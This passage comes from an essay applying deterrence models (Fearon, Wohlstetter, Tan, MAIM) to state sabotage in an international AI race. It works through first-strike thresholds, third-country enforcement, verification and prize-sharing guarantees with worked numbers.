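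The model also assumes that both countries end up with −4 once the victim has retaliated, whichever struck first. If the victim ended up with −6 because it had lost time before retaliating, striking first would become the better choice once a country's fear of attack passed about 67%, even if retaliation were certain. Retaliation has to be prompt and strong as well as certain to remove the advantage of surprise completely.

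Finally, the model covers a single round. Fearon, like Wohlstetter, compares states with large first-strike advantages to two gunslingers. Repetition does not help gunslingers cooperate, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate later. A country that loses a few months of AI progress still can, so rivals could learn to reward restraint and punish attacks if sabotage causes only modest delays, but not if one delay can decide the race.

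Tan uses a different model to make a similar comparison with nuclear weapons. In the nuclear case, π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D is the cost of the war that follows if it does not, and I is the cost of attacking. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose I is 100 and D is 5,000. If a first strike has a 50% chance of disarming the enemy, the prize has to be worth more than 5,200 to justify it. If submarines and hardened missiles reduce that chance to 10%, the prize has to be worth more than 46,000. In Tan's AI race, D cancels out, as explained earlier, so the prize only has to exceed I/π, where π is the chance that the AI is safe. If π is 50%, that threshold is 200. The model leaves out sabotage, but the comparison shows how much a credible second strike can raise the prize needed to justify moving first.

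### Stopping a race and winning one

In the model, the attacker gets +10 because it sabotages its rival and then keeps racing. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state is supposed to disable a rival's bid for dominance and stay restrained itself, so that neither country gets ahead. The saboteur then gains nothing from attacking a harmless program and loses 2 by carrying out the attack. The victim has lost its project but does not face a rival about to dominate it. Deterrence of this kind can be stable without a second strike if states can distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary work.

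*Against racing to AGI* counts slowing a competitor down as part of racing, but not mutual deterrence, which slows both sides. By that definition, a state that sabotages its rival and then speeds up its own program is racing, even if it describes the attack as self-defense.

On the day of the attack, the victim cannot tell whether the saboteur will hold back afterward or sprint ahead. The saboteur may not know either. It might attack fully intending to hold back, then find that a sprint has become safer and more likely to succeed with its main competitor out of the way. This is Fearon's problem of unenforceable promises again. The sabotage shifts power toward the saboteur, which weakens any promise of restraint it made beforehand.

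Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss a saboteur that sprints, but their argument suggests that the sprint would be a new bid for dominance, which third countries could stop even if the victim could not. Inspections would help those countries notice the sprint early, and a government that expected to be noticed and stopped would not try it.

Third countries could substantially raise the chance of stopping a saboteur. If the victim has a 50% chance of doing so and third countries together have an independent 50% chance, the combined chance is 75%. In the model, that is just enough to deter an unprovoked attack, but a state that saw more than a 9% chance of being attacked first would still find it worthwhile to strike first. To raise the combined chance to 95%, third countries would need a 90% chance of success on their own.

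It is unclear who these countries would be. The saboteur's allies might prefer to let it win, and other states might be unable or afraid to stop it. If these countries did act reliably, they would serve the purpose of a second strike by ensuring that someone could still stop the attacker. MAIM would then still depend on an assured response, though that response could come from a country that had not been attacked.

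Verification has a weakness at the end of the race. Tan finds that it slows development but adds instability at the "breakout" stage, when one country could suddenly finish. Inspectors might report a sprint accurately and still leave other governments only weeks to react. Tan's proposed remedy is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. If the follower receives a share S, deploying first is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

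I / ((1 − 2S)π)

With I at 100 and π at 50%, the prize has to exceed 200 if the loser gets nothing, 400 if it gets a quarter, and 2,000 if it gets 45%. The winner would still have to honor the agreement after it became much stronger, so its promise would be more believable if it handed over something in advance. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give up some of its new strength, because doing so may save it from attack.

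A saboteur could do something similar. If it had destroyed 100,000 of its rival's chips to stop a bid for dominance, it could switch off 100,000 of its own and let inspectors confirm this. It would then gain much less of a lead from the attack, and the victim would have less reason to fear a sprint. The offer would be most convincing if the saboteur had agreed to it before the attack and the chips were kept where it could not quickly restart them. But a government that had just risked war to stop its rival might be reluctant to give up its advantage, especially if it suspected the rival had a second project.
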